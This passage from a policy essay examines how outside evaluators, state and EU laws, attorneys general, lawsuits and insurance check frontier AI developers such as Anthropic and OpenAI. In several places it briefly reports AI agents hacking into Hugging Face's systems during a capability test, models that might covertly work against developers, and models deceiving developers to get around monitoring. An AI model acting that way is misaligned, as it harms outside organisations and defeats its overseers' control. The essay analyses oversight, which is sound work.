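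METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting these criteria. It relies on donations, and its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But METR also accepts access and free tokens (the units companies use to charge for model use) from the developers it assesses, and uses them for its own research. If Anthropic cut METR off, some of that research would suffer too.

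METR cannot stop Anthropic from training, using or releasing a model. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but doing so would break a public promise and probably draw wide attention from journalists who cover AI. These consequences would hurt the company, but it could choose to accept them.

In one example of such access, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

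These estimates are uncertain. The main calculation gives a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, while a version that includes models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers, which is a serious concern because a public account of how to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. METR was still free to give its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

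METR began this work two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Future reports will show whether "narrow" redactions leave readers with more information.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before the new access terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

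METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but its main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. This makes the agreement much less reassuring. Safeguards that work may keep a risk low as models improve, but if the risk is low because the models are too weak to do much harm, every stronger model reduces the safety margin.

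Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. An executive could accurately quote METR as agreeing that the risk was low and leave out the doubt about the methods, which is the part of the review that matters most for the next model.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake. Such readers can learn from the review that they should trust the monitoring less, even if they can't judge how much less.

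### OpenAI's four assessors

In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on their announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

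| Assessor | What it examines | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports from a team of six working for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then probably its monitoring | Its own findings |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | One report, on released models only, after six weeks of access |
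| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

The assessors can look closely within these limits. METR, for example, chooses what to prioritize when it examines a training run, and it can sample saved versions of the model and monitoring records.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

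Goodfire is less clearly an independent check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it shouldn't count for much as outside scrutiny.

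OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights to explain its own limits "meta-transparency". They let readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or was unable to look.

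Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, the public would not read about it in the report.

Transluce has no power to stop a release, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board does, and it receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most important term in the agreement, because the committee otherwise depends heavily on management's briefings. Transluce can also appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. It normally tries its contact at the company and the executives first, but it can go directly to the committee if that isn't enough.

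### What the assessors still can't see

NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

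If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Companies have legitimate security reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But this rule is likely to discourage the conversations in which an evaluator learns what to ask about. OpenAI had recently dismissed a researcher who said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, so employees have reason to be careful.

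The May warning before the Hugging Face break-in is a good test of these arrangements. OpenAI's leaders missed its significance. An assessor who could read internal messages or talk freely to the team that noticed the problem might have asked about it, but one with access only to selected models and test results could easily have missed it.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to attempt a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Starting with small pilots is reasonable while both sides are still working out how to protect secrets, but it also means that OpenAI can end its arrangement with Apollo or Transluce by letting a pilot of a few weeks or months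 run out.

### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The Trust had not asked for one on the August report, and Anthropic had not yet declared that it had met the threshold for highly capable models, so METR apparently reviewed that report because Anthropic wanted it to.

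The redaction rule is sensible because somebody outside the company should see the evidence if the public can't. But Anthropic's staff decide what to redact and have a large say in whether a model counts as highly capable. Even when a review is mandatory, the reviewer has no veto, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could read a damning review and go ahead anyway.

The policy's other outside check, the annual procedural review, is broader in that it doesn't depend on redactions or a particular model. It can establish that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right people approved it. A report with the weaknesses METR found in October could still pass, because a company can follow the procedure without making a sound argument.

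### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei argued for embedded evaluators by citing banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fairly describes where METR's staff sit and what they can read, but not what they can do when they find something wrong.

In the United States, federal law gives bank examiners the right to inspect a bank's records whether or not its managers agree. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. The bank can't replace an examiner with a friendlier one or end the examiners' access when a pilot finishes. METR has none of this protection or authority at Anthropic, and only legislation could provide it.

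Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is correct. On independence, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

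The October review is some evidence that these ties have not made METR timid. But METR agreed with the company's conclusion while criticising its argument, which is easier than telling friends that their most important model is too dangerous to use. Gyges also suggests that presenting METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but this goes too far, because Anthropic showed METR evidence that made its own monitoring look worse.

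METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods fail to detect a danger, outside scrutiny could fail at both companies. Having several assessors with different methods, as OpenAI does, gives some protection, provided that more than one of them examines the same danger.

Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so depositors and legislators can't read them, whereas METR publishes its reports. Examiners also don't always use their legal powers in time. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

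### What criticism can do without a veto

Evaluators can arguably be useful without any power to give orders. If METR publishes a finding that a safeguard is weak, employees can demand a better one, directors can question the executives, and legislators can cite the finding when they write a law. A company that ignores the criticism then has to explain why to people it depends on.

Anthropic has revised its reports during METR's reviews. METR reviewed the February 11, 2026 version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a changed version it received on March 3 (METR, 2026). Anthropic also rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low" in a Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version with changes anticipated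 in METR's second review (METR, 2026). These revisions affected Anthropic's public statements, which are easier to change than decisions about a model.

Published reviews may also help employees. Anthropic now restricts who can read the unredacted Risk Report, so METR's review may be the best evidence some employees have that the company's monitoring is weaker than it looks.

METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of AI agents. NPR reports that METR's November findings on the pace of Anthropic's research raised concern in the field, where some people are calling for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI.

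It is harder to show that criticism has stopped anything. Anthropic declared it had met its automated research threshold five days after METR published those findings, and less than three weeks later it delayed training its next model. But the company had already warned investors on November 2 that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR had also been working inside Anthropic for months, so its staff could have influenced the company before they published. It isn't possible to tell from the dates how much influence they had.

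Relying on evaluators also poses a more basic problem. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An evaluator's conclusion is therefore an expert opinion, and outsiders need the evidence behind it to decide whether they agree. Cotra is right that private verification is a poor substitute for public evidence in a field this young. But publishing some evidence would help attackers or reckless competitors, and for that evidence a private review is much better than none.

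Published criticism is also slow. The reviews of Anthropic's August report assessed its models as of mid-July, but METR published them on October 20 and November 5, more than three months later. That is about the usual gap between major releases, so a review may describe models that the company has already replaced. If a model is already in use inside the company, an embedded evaluator may do more good by calling a director the day they find a problem than by publishing an excellent report months later.

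## What the law can enforce when internal checks fail

A company can't opt out of the law the way it can end an outside evaluator's access. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and two state attorneys general set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The table compares the three laws and the OpenAI conditions as of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act | Conditions on OpenAI |
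|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| What they learn | Published frameworks and reports, confidential summaries of internal risks, serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | Whatever they request, including access to the model | Mainly changes to OpenAI's governance |
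| What they can order | Nothing about a model | More reporting | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Nothing without a court |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed amount |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No | Yes, within the EU | Only through a court |
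| Can they stop internal use? | No | No | Disputed | Only through a court, if at all |

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish the summary on the day of release, so the state may not see it until customers already have the model.

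A developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential, and the act gives the office no power to demand the full assessment. A model can do a lot of work inside a company in the three months between summaries.

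Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most incidents the act lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

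OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition. Nobody died, and the models were taking a test of their hacking ability. The state could argue that the test was designed to measure hacking, not escape, but it would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI. The reporting rule may therefore not cover an incident that most people would want a government to know about.

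The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the act for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, but the act gives the state no power to block a model's release. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, delaying it for a month to comply with the framework would cost the company 100 times the maximum fine for one violation. A public lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine, especially if it showed that executives had ignored their own staff.

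### How a company can lower its own legal duty

SB 53 punishes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The weakness is that a company that promises less has less to comply with. Other clauses limit this problem only slightly.

The first limit concerns what a framework must contain. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, and how the developer reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A developer whose framework left out internal use would break the law. But the act doesn't set the thresholds, specify how strong the safeguards must be, or require a pause if the safeguards fail.

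Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model above its biological weapons threshold until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its filters. The company later replaces this with a promise that executives will weigh the test results, the safeguards and the benefits. Both versions describe an approach to the subjects the law requires. If the testers beat the filters and the company releases the model anyway, it violates the first version but complies with the second, as long as executives weighed those factors.

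Second, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new framework and justification four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the old published version still applied when the model was released, and the text doesn't settle this. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

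The clause still helps, because a large developer now breaks the law if it quietly deletes an important promise from its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from sensible revision without a record of changes.

A third clause bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban also covers statements about matters outside the framework the law requires, so Anthropic could face a fine for lying about how well it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a separate document.

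The act may also encourage the vague promises that are already common in these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A specific promise now creates a legal risk that a vague one doesn't, so a company's lawyers have a reason to delete the specific promises that its safety staff would most want to rely on.

SB 53 therefore works best against a company that breaks a clear promise while that promise is still in its framework. This improves on a voluntary policy, which a company could break without being fined. But the law does little about a company that changes the promise before acting against it.

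### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly enacted a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers approved in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model they had determined created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The ban still relied on the company's own judgment, but if its staff had concluded in writing that a model was too dangerous, the company could not have lawfully released it.

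Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back New York's RAISE Act after lobbying by the technology industry (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

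The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), has no ban on releasing dangerous models. It copies most of SB 53, including the definition of a critical safety incident, and has the same basic weakness, but it is tougher in a few places:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which gives the attorney general a better argument against vague wording.
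- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.
- The state has to agree to any alternative schedule for reporting internal risks, whereas in California the developer can choose one.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations that require more reporting.

The act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about whether the model is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

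New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would address vague frameworks more directly. It would require an outside verifier to check each year whether a developer had followed its framework and to identify where the text needed more detail. Developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029, provided neither had a financial stake in the other, and would then have to use state-accredited ones. The verifier could not stop a release, but a published annual summary of a company's failings would make it harder for the company to benefit from a vague promise.

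### The EU's outside criteria

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, regardless of what they have promised. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists examples such as chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking. A developer that deleted loss of control from its own framework would still have to assess and reduce that risk.

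Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. The Commission places more trust in companies that sign, while those that don't can expect more requests for information.

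The Code partly repeats California's problem. Signatories write their own frameworks and their own criteria for acceptable risk, and promise to proceed only if a model meets them, so a company could choose lax criteria. Unlike regulators in California, though, the AI Office can decide that the criteria don't satisfy the Act, even if the company follows them carefully.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Christoph describes three powers that the Commission would normally use in order. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, with outside experts and access to source code if necessary. Finally, it can order the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's offer to fix a problem legally binding.

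Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A developer can also be fined for refusing to provide information or access. Models on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

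These powers matter because the Commission previously had to rely on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, reportedly because of short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman responded that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

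The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes dialogue with developers as the "first tool of choice". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

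### Models that never go on sale

The break-ins of summer 2026 exposed a gap in the EU's rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents at all.

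The Act's text supports arguments both for and against applying it to a model that isn't on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption seems to fit the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to sell it. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach a real company's systems. The Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, not just from its sale or use, which would make little sense if the Act never applied before a sale.

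OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI may have thought the reporting duty applied, or may have reported to avoid a court case over whether it did.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will have trouble stopping internal use. It can't recall a model that nobody has bought, and the computers are probably outside the EU. After an investigation, it could impose a fine based on worldwide turnover, which would give a company a strong reason to comply. But the AI Office would first have to know that the model existed and what it could do.

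### The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it and states supervise how nonprofits use their assets. They used that leverage during the restructuring to preserve the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards or halt a release.

According to Delaware's statement, the committee can block a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This avoids the main problem with SB 53, because OpenAI can't take away the committee's power by raising a threshold in its framework. The nonprofit also keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

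The attorneys general depend on the committee's directors to act first. If the directors blocked a model and OpenAI released it anyway, the attorneys general could go to court. But if the committee approved a dangerous model, or never heard about the danger, there might be no broken condition to enforce. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, which helps protect the committee but reveals little about any particular model. The conditions also bind only OpenAI, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI made no such deal.

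### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can make people pay damages for recklessness, and the prospect of paying should make companies more careful. This works fairly well for car accidents, but less well for disasters too large for a company to pay for.

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts can hold their directors liable for making no good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important legal and safety risks. Boeing's shareholders brought such a case after the two 737 MAX crashes. A Delaware judge let it proceed in September 2021, two and a half years after the second crash, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing because shareholders bring this kind of case on the company's behalf.

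A board that reads a Risk Report and knowingly accepts the risk is much safer from such a suit than one that never asked for a report. Courts mostly examine whether directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, not whether they made the right decision. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the public benefit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public who expects to be harmed by a dangerous model can't sue on this basis. At a listed company, shareholders need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a suit.

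A shareholder could try to get a court order before a release. But the shareholder would need to know about the danger, and few people outside the company do. Shareholders may also prefer the release.

Victims can sue the company, but they must prove an injury and connect it to a particular model. This is easiest after something like a break-in by an AI agent, where logs may show what the agent did. Bot Mutiny's tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents already lists a Hugging Face lawsuit. A case is harder to make if somebody builds a biological weapon with help from several models and a textbook.

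A company also can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying $1 trillion. If the disaster killed most people, there might be no court left to make the company pay anything. The company therefore has a reason to take risks that are bad for everyone else.

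The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for near misses, while it still had money and people could still learn from them. However, the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a near miss caused $1 million in damage, the total award would normally stay below about $10 million.

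Insurers can act earlier, by refusing to cover a company that doesn't monitor its models or by charging it more. But they base prices on past losses, and there is no record of losses from AI catastrophes. They also cap payouts, so the company and the public still bear the worst losses. An insurer might be good at getting developers to check their access controls but of little help in deciding whether to release a model that could automate AI research.

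### Why stronger laws are missing

Governments know less than the companies do. California receives summaries that developers write. The EU can demand more, but its officials have to know what to ask for, and they won't request test results for a research model they have never heard of.

Expertise is scarce too. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit is a respectable team, and most of its members have technical backgrounds, but it supervises every major developer. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have gone through many generations of models.

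Legal procedure is also slow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Long limits make sense for punishing past conduct, but incidents can happen within days, as when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems three days after they were back online.

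Lobbying has weakened several of these laws. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure. California State Assembly staff note that the bill also lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The sponsors had reason to compromise, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, after a huge lobbying campaign in 2024. Passing a weak law is better than passing none, but companies that know this history may expect their lobbying to succeed again.

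State laws could also lose their force. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it can discourage a state from enforcing one.

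Federal proposals have become more ambitious. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill proposes fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a continuing violation would reach California's maximum fine on the fourth day and cost about $91 million over a year. That would be a much better deterrent, although a company with a very profitable model could still afford it.

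In November, Amodei outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development. Embedded evaluators would gain the most from such a law, because if it guaranteed their access, a company could no longer remove them by ending a pilot. But this was an early outline from the head of one company, not a bill.

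The UK has an institute with expertise in testing models, but it depends on agreements with developers. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain therefore does not seem close to creating a binding power to stop a model.

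Competition between countries makes enforcement harder. A government that stops a domestic developer may worry that a foreign one will take the lead. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and considers a general halt infeasible. The EU has a different problem, because the companies it most needs to regulate are American, and Trump has threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules. Officials deciding whether to order the withdrawal of a leading American model would know that the order could start a trade dispute.

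### When the regulator fails

A regulator that can stop a model can also make mistakes. It might hire mostly from the companies it supervises, or rely on their staff to explain the evidence, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. If everyone else treats its approval as final, the regulator becomes a single point of failure.

Governments also want to use these models, and one that needs a model for its military might be the least willing to stop it. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An official could also abuse the power to stop models, for instance to punish a developer that criticised the government, so companies would need a quick way to appeal.

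Companies might relax their own checks if they expect a regulator to catch their mistakes. Suppose a company's internal checks miss 10% of dangerous models and a regulator's checks miss 30%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 3%. But if the company gets careless and its checks start to miss 40%, together they miss 12%, and the public is less safe than it would be with the company's original checks alone.

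This is a good argument against letting a regulator's approval replace a company's own judgment, but not against giving the regulator the power to stop models. A law can grant that veto and still hold the company fully liable for whatever the regulator lets through. Even if the regulator proved useless, the company would have the same legal reasons to be careful as before.

Several regulators are also safer than one. Other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the US regulator did. A federal law that replaced the state rules with a single agency would remove this duplication, which companies understandably dislike because they have to file similar reports in several places. SB 53 has a better solution for incident reports. California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least about as strict, and it must withdraw that permission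 if that changes.
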